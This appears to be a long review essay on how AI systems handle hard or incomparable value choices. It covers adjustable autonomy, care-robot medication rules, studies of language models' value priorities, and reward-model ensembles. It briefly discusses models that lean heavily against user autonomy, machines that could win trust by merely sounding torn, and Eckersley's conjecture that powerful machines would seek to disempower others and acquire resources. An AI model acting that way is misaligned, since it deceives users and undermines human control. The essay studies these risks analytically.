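A career app can wait a month for a person's answer, but a self-driving car may have less than a second. If a driver who has been reading needs five seconds to look up and take in the road, a car going 90 kilometres an hour travels 125 metres before the driver can decide anything. Wang expects driving to involve many hard choices, such as how to divide risk between passengers and other road users, and thinks handing every hard choice back to people would probably be just as impractical in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military systems.

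A self-driving car that must choose quickly can't stop to ask its passenger, but the passenger could say before setting off how much delay they would accept to give cyclists more room. The argument that machines should decide because there is no time to ask is therefore strongest for conflicts that nobody foresaw. For slower decisions, it depends on whether the answer is worth waiting for.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

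In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) studied machines that vary how much they decide for themselves. Their main test was Electric Elves, a system that served a research group at the University of Southern California for more than six months. Each researcher had a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give talks and order lunch. Friday's hardest task was judging whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user had the information, but constant questions were disruptive, and colleagues might sit idle while Friday waited for a reply.

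Earlier systems typically chose once whether to act alone or hand the decision to a person and wait for a reply. This failed badly when Scerri and colleagues tried it with a team, because a user might be out of contact while everyone else depended on the answer. They instead let their software assistant, Friday, plan a sequence of steps. It could ask the user, take the decision back if no reply came, and tell the others that the meeting would start late to allow more time for a decision.

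An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose Friday's own decision is worth 6 on average and the user's is worth 10. In any minute before the user replies, there is a 20% chance that a reply will come. The first minute of waiting costs the group 0.25, the second 0.5, the third 0.75 and so on, as more people arrive and sit idle. Another minute is worth waiting only if

chance of a reply × (value of the user's decision − value of Friday's decision) > cost of that minute.

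The left-hand side is always 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8. This is more than the loss from waiting a third minute but less than the loss from waiting a fourth, so Friday should wait three minutes and then decide for itself.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6.0 |
| Ask, and decide after three minutes without a reply | 6.8 |
| Ask, and wait as long as it takes | 3.8 |
| Postpone the meeting by ten minutes at a cost of 2, ask, and decide if no reply comes | 7.6 |

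An agent that always waits for a person does worse here than one that never asks, even though the person's decisions are much better. When postponing isn't an option, Friday also shouldn't ask if the penalty to the user from the interruption itself is more than about 0.8.

In experiments by Scerri and colleagues, the agent made more decisions alone as the penalty for handing over control rose. It also acted more independently when the penalty for rearranging the team's plans was very low or very high than when it was in between. Some users wanted to override the agent's calculation, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or insist on making certain decisions themselves.

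The formula assumes that the person's decision would be better than the machine's, but in a hard choice neither option is better. If the machine classifies a choice as hard with certainty, the formula puts the gain from asking at zero and implies that the machine should never wait. Waiting could still be justified if the user has a clear preference that the machine failed to predict, so that the choice isn't hard, or if it matters that the user makes the choice, as Chang's account of commitment implies. If making the choice were worth 1 to Friday's user, the expected gain from a minute's wait would be 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is less than the loss from even the first minute of delay. For a choice of career, the value could be far greater and a day's delay would do almost no harm.

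### Three ways to end a hard choice

Wang says a machine that has identified a hard choice could defer to a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve the choice by revising its own objectives. Wang uses "resolve" only for deliberation that takes the chooser from having no preference to having one and changes the chooser in the process. Sartre's student remakes himself if he thinks the matter through and decides to fight, whereas tossing a coin would select an option but leave him as undecided as before.

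According to Wang, no known technology lets a machine resolve a choice in this sense. Some systems can adjust their own reward functions, but they do so under higher-level rules that people wrote for their own purposes. Wang offers the claim that no such technology exists as a judgement, since it is hard to prove.

Software can carry out the mechanical part of such a revision by narrowing the range of weights it accepts. Suppose travel software accepts any weight on affordability from 0.4 to 0.6. It can't rank Lisbon, which scores 8 on affordability and 5 on the other criterion, against Barcelona, which scores 5 and 8, because Lisbon ranks higher at weights above 0.5 and Barcelona at weights below it. After reviewing its client's past trips, the software narrows the range to between 0.4 and 0.48, which puts Barcelona ahead. If it keeps the new range, its later choices will be consistent with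 this one.

Wang would answer that the designers wrote the rule for narrowing the range. People's ways of revising their priorities also have outside sources, such as upbringing, but Wang points out that they don't usually serve a higher authority's purposes. People are more independent in this sense, but it isn't clear why anyone would want that kind of independence in a machine that works for them. The client wants software that settles on Barcelona for reasons the client would accept, and might be alarmed to learn that it had developed preferences of its own.

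Wang gives two reasons for building machines that could revise their objectives. First, some hard choices may be too serious for a coin toss but leave no time to consult a person. Second, randomising breaks the link between a machine's internal state and what it does, so if machines can ever be accountable for hard choices, they must resolve those choices rather than randomise. Wang calls that a big "if", because most philosophers doubt that machines can be accountable at all.

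However, a machine that can change its objectives might adopt goals that conflict with ours, and keeping the changes within safe limits would be difficult. Its decisions would also be harder to explain. People may want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves even if machines become able to make them, and Wang does not reach a conclusion.

The reasons for letting machines settle these trade-offs look weaker. Picking at random need not leave anyone unaccountable, because a hospital that installs a lottery is answerable for using it. For emergencies, people can agree on weights or rules in advance, when they have time to think, and have the machine apply them. Wang sets such methods aside because they don't amount to resolving a hard choice. But someone in an emergency needs the machine to do something defensible, and it can do that without changing its own objectives.

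### Do language models choose?

Wang's main examples are cars and organ allocation, because Wang doesn't think language models really choose. In Wang's view, a model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona is playing the part of a decision-maker by predicting text, and saving money and eating good seafood are not its own objectives. Wang says the same of models that can act directly, because they work the same way underneath.

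This is harder to accept now that language-model agents buy things and send email for their users. If an agent books Barcelona, its user can no longer spend that money on Lisbon. Wang treats a car's planning software as a decision-maker although it has no stake in arriving, so by that standard an agent can be one too, even if it has no stake in the trip.

Wang's better argument is that the two kinds of system work differently. Engineers can point to the weights in a car's planner, but it is hard to interpret what happens inside a language model as weighing objectives. This makes the agent's trade-offs harder to inspect, but the agent still makes them. Even if Wang is right that the agent has no preferences in the decision theorist's sense, the user can reasonably ask who decided that better architecture was worth the extra money.

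Time pressure justifies less autonomy for these agents than for a self-driving car, because an agent can often postpone a decision by making a refundable reservation or leaving an email as a draft. The number of choices is more often the problem. A weekly grocery order might involve 30 small trade-offs between price, quality and packaging, and answering 30 questions could take the user longer than shopping. It makes sense for the agent to settle those trade-offs itself and ask before it does anything expensive or hard to undo.

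### Sparing people a tragic choice

The main drawbacks of involving a person discussed so far are time and interruption. The legal philosopher John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that the choice itself can be a burden worth removing. Moral demands often conflict in ways that make it impossible to satisfy them all. Danaher says people can cope by telling themselves there was no real conflict, making the choice and living with the guilt, or delegating the choice to someone else.

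Delegating to another person moves the burden onto them. Danaher thinks that delegating to a machine could reduce the burden, provided we accept what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and nobody is fully responsible. He welcomes some of these gaps, whereas most writers on the subject want to close them or deny that they exist.

If a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it, letting software allocate it spares the doctor from choosing who goes without. The hospital that chose the software and the people who wrote its criteria can still answer for those criteria. Their burden is probably lighter than the doctor's would have been, because they were deciding about types of case rather than about two people in front of them. Delegation can therefore help the doctor without creating a responsibility gap, which supports Danaher's case for delegating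 but weakens the claim that we must accept a gap to benefit.

Another objection is that guilt can be useful. A doctor who has had to turn a patient away has a strong motive to campaign for a second ventilator, while an administrator reading a log may not. The patient's family may also want someone to explain the decision and apologise. A hospital could address some of these concerns by reviewing every such case and having a named person speak to the family, though that person would take on part of the burden.

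Letting a machine decide offers less relief in personal life. If Sartre's student had let a machine send him to England, he would still have left his mother, and he might have felt worse for not making the decision himself. Danaher's argument is most convincing for people whose jobs repeatedly force them to choose between strangers.

### Picking at random

In some tragic choices, the chooser has nothing to deliberate about. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin, 2023) uses an example from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at Auschwitz tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will die, and says that both will die if she refuses. Tassella and her co-authors call this dilemma symmetrical because the same reason, Sophie's love for her children, counts equally for saving each. Some philosophers deny that such dilemmas are possible, since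 Sophie would be both required and forbidden to save each child.

Tassella and colleagues suggest that machines could help with dilemmas by supplying information and computing power, but neither would help Sophie choose which child to save. Drawing lots would at least save one child, give each the same chance and spare her from ranking them. Lots would be appropriate even though the options may not be exactly equal. If the guard promised the elder child a slightly larger ration after being saved, few people would think that this settled the matter, so the options were not tied by the small-improvement test.

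A similar question arises when two patients need the only dose of a drug, which would give one a 70% chance of recovery and the other a 71% chance. A machine that ranks patients by their chances will always treat the second. A lottery lowers the chance of a recovery from 71% to 70.5%, which many people would accept for fairness. If the chances were 30% and 90%, a lottery would lower it from 90% to 60%, and far fewer people would accept that. Someone has to decide how large a difference is too large for a lottery, so picking at random still requires a value judgement.

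When a machine picks arbitrarily, it should use a real lottery. A fixed rule, such as treating the patient whose name comes first in the alphabet, would disadvantage the same people every time. Wang notes that randomising is also fast and cheap. A hospital can record each draw so that families can check that it was fair.

### The patient who refuses medication

A care robot can face a conflict between values that is neither symmetrical nor always urgent. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, imagine a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine and can also administer it. When the patient refuses, respect for their autonomy counts in favour of leaving them alone, and preventing harm counts in favour of giving them the medicine. Townsend and colleagues don't want the robot to make this choice. They want people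 to write rules in advance, with exceptions, which the robot then carries out:

| Medicine | Example | What the robot does after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and urgent | Inhaler | Administers it and calls for support immediately |
| Critical but less urgent | Antibiotic | Stands off for two hours, then administers it and calls for support |
| Not critical | Vitamin | Does not administer it, and counts the refusal |
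| Not critical, after ten refusals in a row | Vitamin | Calls for support and resets the count |

To make the rules fair, Townsend and colleagues ask the people who write them to imagine that they don't know what position they will occupy and could be the patient. The case is hypothetical, and the group has not yet interviewed the doctors, nurses and carers who would supply real rules.

These rules work quickly, but they depend on how critical and urgent the medicine is and don't account for whether the patient understands the risk. A robot following them would treat a confused patient who pushes an inhaler away the same as a lucid one who has decided against it. Medical ethics generally lets competent adults refuse even life-saving treatment, so the rule for urgent medicine looks wrong for the lucid patient. Townsend and colleagues accept that real situations may require an assessment of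 the patient's emotional or cognitive state. But a robot that made this assessment would be making the kind of judgement they reserve for people, so calling for support is the safer part of the rule.

People's decisions can also change when programmers turn them into code. Under the written rule, the robot leaves the patient alone for two hours if a critical medicine is of low or moderate urgency. The published code has the robot act *within* two hours, so it could act after five minutes. The code also applies the two-hour limit only to low urgency, so the one-minute limit still covers moderate urgency. A robot running this code could force medicine on a patient during the two hours it was meant to wait. The people who wrote the rule would need to see what the robot does in concrete cases before they could be confident that it follows their decision.

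Tassella and colleagues compare three ways for a machine to learn a user's preferences. Asking the user every time is technically simplest but leaves most of the work to the user. Having the user set preferences in advance, as written rules, saves effort later, though foreseeing every situation may be daunting. Inferring preferences by observing the user's daily life demands the least effort from the user, but it is the most intrusive method and may not yet be feasible.

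*Machine Ethics in Care* discusses a more personal approach, in which a care robot acts as its user's "moral avatar" and follows the user's own values. If a patient had always put independence before a longer life, the robot might leave them alone. This would address the worry that carers' rules override what patients want, but it would not settle every refusal. A patient who has always valued their health may still refuse an inhaler today, and the robot would have to choose between the long-held value and the present wish.

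### How language models settle value conflicts now

Language models already settle conflicts like these in conversation, often without a specific rule for the case. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 23 models from six companies with those of 1,649 adults in the United States. Each of its ten scenarios involves a conflict between two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity). In one, a user with little savings has had a bad day at work and wants help with a resignation letter. The helpful response is to talk through the user's finances before writing anything, while the response that respects autonomy is to write the letter straight away.

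People answered each question twice, with the options in reverse order the second time. Each model answered 21 differently worded versions, also in both orders. The percentages below count only answers that stayed the same when the order changed.

| Scenario | Value that most people chose | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student paper on racial achievement gaps | Honesty over equity | 57% | 15% |
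| Powerful drone for disaster relief | Autonomy over safety | 55% | 14% |
| Stopping antidepressants without a doctor | Safety over helpfulness | 57% | 92% |
| Evidence that a company hid drug-trial data | Honesty over safety | 53% | 48% |
| Satirical sketch using gender stereotypes | Autonomy over equity | 74% | 30% |
| Large firm or minority-owned contractor | Helpfulness over equity | 52% | 65% |
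| Loan approvals in poorer neighbourhoods | Safety over equity | 58% | 39% |
| Giving up chemotherapy | Honesty over autonomy | 62% | 99% |
| Feedback on an unready novel | Honesty over helpfulness | 72% | 87% |
| Resigning after a bad day | Helpfulness over autonomy | 64% | 98% |

Mitic and colleagues write that the majority of models opposed the human majority in three scenarios, and that where the two majorities agreed, 87% to 99% of the models' answers matched the human one. In their own figures, the majorities differ in five scenarios, although one is close to an even split, and only 65% of the models' answers matched in the contractor scenario. The general pattern still holds, with people dividing fairly evenly on most questions and the models usually leaning heavily one way.

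The models were especially reluctant to choose autonomy. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 never chose it in about 80 consistent answers each. People chose it 46% of the time when the stakes were high, as with the drone and the chemotherapy, and 54% when they were low, as with the sketch and the resignation letter. Developers may have intended caution about a drone that could carry dangerous loads, but the same caution is harder to defend for a comedy sketch. Grok 4 was an exception and chose autonomy in 41% of its high-stakes answers and 33% of its low-stakes ones.

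The agreement between models is weaker evidence than 23 separate opinions would be, because seven of the models are OpenAI's and five are Meta's. The study tested only default behaviour, so the models might have given a blunt answer or a quick letter to a user who asked for one. Its newest models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the latest.

Uniform answers are not necessarily bad for users, either. In the resignation scenario, 64% of people preferred the helpful response. A model that always gave it would suit 64% of users, whereas one that chose it at random 64% of the time would suit only 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54%. If a model can't ask users what they prefer, always giving the majority's choice therefore suits more people than varying its answers to match the split. But the remaining 36% would never get the response they prefer, and asking would serve both groups.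 The models' mixture of answers is a clearer failure in the case of the satirical sketch. If users' views are unrelated to which model they use, that mixture would suit about 40% of them, compared with 74% if the models always helped with the sketch as written.

In an earlier study, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) also found similar priorities in models from different companies. They examined two datasets of paired answers that developers use to train models to match human preferences. They had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". Principles favoured different answers in 15% to 20% of the pairs. The researchers calculated a priority for each principle from the winners of these conflicts, much as chess ratings are calculated from the results of games. A principle with a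 priority one point higher than another's should win about 73% of their conflicts.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 generally ranked the principles alike, with democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views mostly near the top. They differed more from the human labellers than from each other. The models ordered between 35% and 53% of pairs of principles differently from the human ranking in one dataset, and between 16% and 25% in the other.

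The human ranking is an imperfect standard, because the people who labelled the first dataset chose against all the relevant principles in 29% of the cases where those principles agreed. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion, but *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that the labellers may instead have misread or ignored the principles. Using GPT-4o as the judge is also a problem. It almost never disagreed with a consensus it had identified itself, and other models that interpret the principles as it does may look more principled than the human labellers for the same reason.

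Together, the two studies suggest that users who dislike how one company's model settles a conflict may not find a very different default elsewhere. Mitic and colleagues propose adding a few models with distinct priorities. They calculate that two such models, one devoted to honesty and one to autonomy, would serve people better on average than all 23 existing models.

That result depends heavily on how Mitic and colleagues measure a good match. They multiply a person's weight on each value by the model's weight on it and add up the results. Take someone who gives autonomy 0.3, equity 0.1 and each of the other three values 0.2. A model with the same weights scores 0.09 + 0.01 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.22, while a model that puts all its weight on autonomy scores 0.3. The measure therefore ranks a single-value model above one that matches the person exactly. When they instead measured the distance between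 people's weights and models' weights, the two single-value models did 3.6 times worse than the existing 23. Three models with more balanced weights did slightly better than the 23, and the calculation still suggested a shortage of models that give autonomy more weight.

Neither study shows whether a model treats any of these choices as hard. Wang objects that the conflicts Buyl and colleagues count are essentially cases in which neither answer dominates the other, which leaves open whether one is better overall. The near-unanimous answers in the newer study are just as ambiguous. A model that rated one option clearly better would choose it every time, but so would a model that rated the two almost equal and always broke the tie the same way.

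## Can a machine tell incomparable options from equal or uncertain ones?

The language models' near-unanimous answers could not show whether any choice was hard for the models. Wang describes a deeper difficulty, the identification problem, which is that machines designed as optimisers have no built-in way to tell incomparable options from equal ones. Any plan for machines to hand hard choices to people depends on solving this problem, because the machine must first identify which choices are hard.

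### What the two standard methods miss

A weighted sum is a single score, so it can't represent incomparability, for the reasons Goodman and Abel et al. gave. Wang argues that a Pareto front can't either, because two options can both be on it even when one is plainly preferable, as preventing the Holocaust is to eating a piece of cake. Two options on the front can also be equally good, as 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges are for a shopper who is indifferent between them.

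The complaint about equality doesn't apply to dominance, which passes the small-improvement test, as it did with the three weekends. Suppose two actions score A = (0.8, 0.4) and B = (0.5, 0.7) on two moral values. Neither dominates the other, and improving A to A+ = (0.82, 0.42) doesn't change that. A machine that ranked actions by dominance alone would treat two as equal only if their scores were identical.

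The main problem with dominance is that it leaves far too many pairs unranked. Raising A's first score from 0.8 to 1 would not make A dominate B, and neither would any other improvement on the first value alone. But on Broome's account, a large enough improvement should settle the choice. A useful test for hard choices has to rank the Holocaust and the cake while leaving A and B unranked.

### Hesitation in a machine's output

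Wang rejects high entropy as a sign of a hard choice. Many systems assign a probability to each possible output, and entropy measures how evenly those probabilities are spread. With two options, a 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90/10 split has about 0.47. Wang's reason is that a system may also split its probabilities evenly when it considers two options equal or lacks information about them.

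If a system splits its choices 50/50 between two options because it rates them equal, slightly improving one should shift the split sharply. Supplying the missing facts should shift it if the cause is ignorance. A split that persists after both changes is better evidence of incomparability, although the system may have overlooked the improvement. Wang doubts that choice behaviour alone can ever establish incomparability, which depends on how the values at stake relate to each other.

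Language models tend to express indecision only rarely. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of patients who needed the same kidney and differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Across 14 pairs, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of the answers from eight models. That gap partly reflects disagreement between people who may each have been sure of their answer. Stronger evidence is that the models rarely chose a coin flip when the researchers offered one. Training on a small number of human decisions made them express indecision more often, but didn't fully reproduce the human pattern. A coin flip is ambiguous, though, since someone might ask for one because the patients seem equal, because they seem incomparable, or because it is unclear who would benefit more.

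Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested something closer to dominance. They gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. In some cases neither bundle was better item by item, so the ranking didn't settle the question. The models almost always chose the bundle that contained the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle held nothing else and the other held 20 items. Their answers seldom mentioned this assumption. When the models could write and run code, they built the assumption into their programs and got every one of these comparisons wrong.

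Letting models answer "there is not enough information to decide" did not reliably fix the problem. In a related task, models had to work out whether a set of stated comparisons implied that one item ranked above another. The extra option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise unanswerable questions, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer when the comparisons settled the question.

These experiments concern missing information, not incomparability, because the person whose ranking the models saw might have had a firm preference between the bundles. Newer models have also been released since. But a hard choice leaves a gap in the ranking too, and a model that silently fills such gaps with its own rule will probably struggle to detect hard choices.

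### What goes wrong when a machine can't tell

One of the three harms Wang names is the blockage problem, which arises when a machine has to serve several values and no exact weights are correct. Suppose every expert agrees on what matters and accepts any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 on the first value. No uncertainty or disagreement remains, yet they would all call some choices hard. A machine with a single weight would treat those choices as settled.

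How much this matters depends on what the machine is for. A machine that uses a weight of 0.55 makes no single choice the experts would forbid, but it wrongly presents A as better than B when B was just as defensible. That is a serious mistake if a hospital committee expected to decide such cases itself, and much less serious if the machine is a thermostat.

The untrustworthiness problem is that people may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. If Sartre's student had found his choice easy, we would have thought something was wrong with him. But language models can already describe a choice as agonising, so a machine could gain this trust by sounding torn without changing how it treats the options.

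The unreliability problem affects machines that learn from people's choices, because the record of a choice doesn't show the reason for it. Someone who picks Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking it over. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly describes how forced choices make incomplete preferences look complete.

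### Ranking options only when all permissible weights agree

Wang's proposed repair builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's philosophical account of incomparability in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2021), which starts from the set of permissible preference orderings. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher. Two options are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them equally, and incomparable if the permissible orderings disagree, usually because there are different reasonable ways to weigh the objectives. For example, a permissible ordering can rank Bach as a greater genius than Einstein, or the reverse, but it cannot rank the mediocre composer Salieri above Einstein.

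Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the permissible orderings to the members of a jury, and Wang suggests building the jury into the machine. The machine would contain an ensemble of reward models, each with slightly different weights. It would then apply the rule that theorists after Aumann used for incomplete preferences, and prefer one option to another only if the models were unanimous. With two values and a weight w on the first, it ranks x above y only if

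wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂ > wy₁ + (1 − w)y₂ for every permissible w.

Suppose the permissible weights run from 0.4 to 0.6, and add a third action, C, to the earlier example:

| Action | Scores | Total when w = 0.4 | Total when w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| A+ | (0.82, 0.42) | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| B | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| C | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.72 | 0.78 |

B beats A at a weight of 0.4 and loses to it at 0.6, so the machine leaves them unranked. It also leaves B and A+ unranked, although A+ beats A at every weight. The small-improvement test checks for this pattern. If both of A's scores rose by more than 0.06, A would beat B at every permissible weight and the choice would no longer be hard. C scores lower than B on the second value, so it doesn't dominate B, but it still beats B at every permissible weight.

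The weighted sum and Pareto dominance turn out to be the two extremes of this method:

| Permissible weights | A and B | A+ and B | C and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | Equal | A+ is better | C is better |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Unranked | Unranked | C is better |
| Every weight between 0 and 1 | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |

If only one weight is permissible, the result is the ordinary weighted sum, under which A and B tie and the slightest improvement breaks the tie. If every positive weighting is permissible, x beats y under all of them only when x dominates y. A weight close to 1 makes the ranking depend almost entirely on the first value, and a weight close to 0 makes it depend almost entirely on the second, so x loses under some weighting if it is worse than y on either value.

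Wang expects an ensemble to be slower and use more computation than a single model. A machine that already keeps separate scores for each value, as Chaput's does, need not have this problem. The gap between two options' totals changes in a straight line as w changes, so if one option wins at both ends of the range, it wins everywhere in between. The machine only has to calculate each option's totals at 0.4 and 0.6 and apply its usual dominance filter to those totals. With four values and every weight between 0.2 and 0.3, it needs six totals per option, one for each way of giving two values 0.3 and the other two 0.2.

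### Equality and compromise

The ensemble is less successful at identifying equality. Wang says that its members will all report a tie when the options are identical, but Wang's complaint about the Pareto front was that it couldn't recognise a shopper who is indifferent between two *different* bundles. That shopper values 2 apples exactly as much as 3 oranges, which fixes the weight on apples at 0.6. If the ensemble's weights cover any wider range, the bundles tie only at 0.6, and the machine calls them incomparable. A set of weights can represent this shopper only if it fixes the exchange rate between apples and oranges exactly, though it may leave the weight on pears open.

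A designer also has to decide whether each member picks a single best option or compares options in pairs. Wang describes the first method, in which each reward model picks its best option and conflicting picks indicate a hard choice. Comparing pairs can give a different list. In the drug example, giving one patient the whole dose scored (1, 0) or (0, 1), and splitting the dose scored (0.4, 0.4). With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, neither whole dose beats the split at every weight, so a machine that compares pairs keeps all three options. But no weighting ranks the split first, so no member would pick it. A doctor who saw only the members' picks would have to choose which patient goes without, and wouldn't be shown the option of splitting the dose.

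Comparing pairs avoids this problem when the range of weights is wide. With weights from 0.45 to 0.55, though, either whole dose beats the split at every weight, so both rules exclude the split. Hájek and Rabinowicz don't require permissible orderings to be weighted sums, so a designer could also include an ordering that gives extra importance to the worse-off patient. Checking only the ends of the range would then no longer be enough.

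### Who fixes the range

Someone has to specify which weights an ensemble may use, and the machine then works out which new choices are hard. One way to set the range of weights is to start from comparisons that people find easy. If a user is sure that C is better than B, the weight on the first value must be above 0.2. If the user is also sure that B is better than an action scoring (0.74, 0.34), the weight must be below 0.6. Each confident judgement narrows the range, and a pair stays unranked if the remaining weights give different rankings.

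For a private choice, the user's own judgements seem the right source for the range of reasonable weights. When a machine allocates organs, people will disagree about which comparisons are easy, and whoever sets the range decides which trade-offs reach a committee. Setting the range is therefore a decision about power, even when a wide range makes it look modest. An official could keep a controversial trade-off from the committee by declaring a few inconvenient weights unreasonable.

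The edge of the range causes a different problem. The machine might have to choose between B and an action scoring (0.73, 0.33). If the permissible weights stop at 0.6, B scores higher under all of them and the machine acts. If they stop at 0.62, the other action scores higher under some of them and the machine asks. Nobody could defend one cut-off over the other. Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that the set of permissible orderings may have blurred edges, in which case it can be indeterminate whether two options are incomparable, but they leave this out of their formal model.

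Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea that incomparability comes in degrees offers a practical way round the problem. They call an option "almost better" when nearly all the permissible orderings favour it, and they allow more reasonable orderings to count for more. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 counts equally, A beats B on half of them, A+ beats B on two thirds, and an action scoring (0.85, 0.45) beats B on 92%. A machine could act whenever one option won on at least 90% of the weights and ask otherwise. It would then choose B over (0.73, 0.33) whether the range stopped at 0.6 or at 0.62, since B wins on more than 98% of the weights even in the wider range.

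Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, ask how one should choose when an option is almost better. They find it plausible that if all permissible rankings but one favour an option, one ought to choose it. The difficulty is that a series of such choices can end badly, as an example from Hájek and Rabinowicz shows. Some people spend their lives listening to Bach, a larger number could listen to Strauss instead, more still to the saxophonist Kenny G, and a huge number to the local army band. Three jurors all think that more listeners can make up for slightly worse music, but not for a drop from music to muzak, and they disagree about where muzak begins:

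| Where muzak begins | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| The army band | Kenny G, Strauss, Bach, army band |
| Kenny G | Strauss, Bach, army band, Kenny G |
| Strauss | Bach, army band, Kenny G, Strauss |

Each step from Bach to Strauss, from Strauss to Kenny G and from Kenny G to the army band has the support of two of the three jurors. A machine that acted on two-thirds support at every step would therefore end up with the army band, even though all three jurors prefer Bach. Requiring more support doesn't always remove the danger, because Hájek and Rabinowicz can build a longer sequence of this kind for any level of support short of unanimity.

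A machine that uses weighted sums of only two values can't go round in a circle like this. The weights at which one option beats another always form an unbroken stretch from one end of the range, so any stretch covering more than half the range includes the middle weight. Every step the machine takes is therefore an improvement at that weight. This guarantee fails with three or more values and a handful of separate weightings, so a designer would need to make the machine remember the options it had given up.

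### Incomparable or merely unknown?

The same calculation can also represent uncertainty. Engineers who use robust optimisation plan for a range of possible weights because they don't know the correct one. Wang distinguishes this from the ensemble, which uses a set of separate, exact weightings instead of a continuous range and doesn't assume that a correct weighting exists. For weighted sums, using a continuous range instead of separate weightings doesn't change which pairs are ranked, because if one option ranks above another at both ends of the range, it also does so at every weighting in between.

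When some weights in the range favor A and others favor B, the options may be incomparable or the machine may only be uncertain, depending on why the designer made the range wide. Travel software that lacks information about how much its client cares about money should look for more evidence, but evidence won't produce an exact rate of exchange if the client doesn't have one. A machine could distinguish incomparability from uncertainty by holding several possible ranges. Suppose it has two candidate ranges for a user's permissible weights, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.55 to 0.7. A and B are incomparable on the first range, but A is better on the second. The machine is then uncertain whether the options are incomparable, and a question about the user's priorities could settle that.

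The ensemble also doesn't show which philosophical explanation of hard choices is correct. Hájek and Rabinowicz note that someone who attributes hard choices to vagueness could use the same model and treat each ordering as one way of making "better" precise. This helps designers because the machine can be useful before philosophers agree on an explanation.

### The argument from impossibility theorems

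The case for gaps in a machine's ranking so far has rested on intuitions about hard choices. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues for them from proofs in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The proofs show that no complete ranking can satisfy several principles that each seem hard to reject. One of them, due to Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles, illustrated here with invented welfare levels:

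1. Start with a population of people whose lives are all excellent, at level 90. Raising them to 91 and adding people at level 1, whose lives are just worth living, doesn't make things worse.
2. If enough people were added, it is at least as good for everyone to be at level 2 instead, because this removes the inequality.
3. It is better still for the same number of people all to be at level 3.
4. But some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If the original population is one of these, it is at least as good as the one at level 3.

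The first three steps imply that the last population is better than the original, and the fourth implies that it is not. Eckersley concludes that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective that ranks every outcome. They could instead use a partial ranking, which leaves some of these comparisons open.

Eckersley proves that leaving one comparison open is never enough. In an ensemble, if the first three steps held in every permissible ordering, the fourth would have to fail in every one, so it would be settled too. At least two steps must therefore hold in some orderings and fail in others.

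A parallel result holds for a machine that assigns each comparison a probability of being correct. Any complete ordering breaks at least one of the four steps, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 100%, and at least one step has at least a 25% chance of being wrong. With n steps, that minimum is 1/n. Eckersley prefers probabilities for some purposes because they suggest a rule for action: the machine takes the option most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. However, this version treats the gaps in the ranking as uncertainty, which is compatible with a hidden correct ranking. The partial ranking fits Wang's idea of incomparability better but gives less guidance. Eckersley lists several possible responses, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing randomly and searching for a clearly better action, but considers none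 of them ideal.

The theorems prove that a complete ranking must give up a principle, but they don't show that giving one up is worse than leaving gaps. Some philosophers accept that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be best. Eckersley answers that it would be irresponsible to build a contested principle into a machine while there is so little agreement. This is a reasonable political argument, but it doesn't establish that the outcomes are incomparable.

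Leaving options incomparable may also have a less obvious drawback. Arrhenius and Stefánsson argue that Hájek and Rabinowicz can avoid the conclusion about vast populations only by giving inequality a great deal of weight. Hájek and Rabinowicz would then have to say that one population isn't worse than another of the same size in which everyone is better off. If each person's welfare is an objective, that violates the dominance rule. An ensemble of weighted sums with positive weights always satisfies this rule, so it couldn't avoid the conclusion this way.

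Eckersley also conjectures that powerful machines with open-ended objectives held with certainty will almost always try to disempower others, while machines with uncertain objectives will do so only to those who threaten a wide range of objectives. The paper offers no proof, and the second part seems too optimistic. Disagreement within an ensemble restrains a machine only on the matters in dispute, so if more resources would help under every permissible ordering, the whole ensemble would favor acquiring them.

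### Tests of the idea

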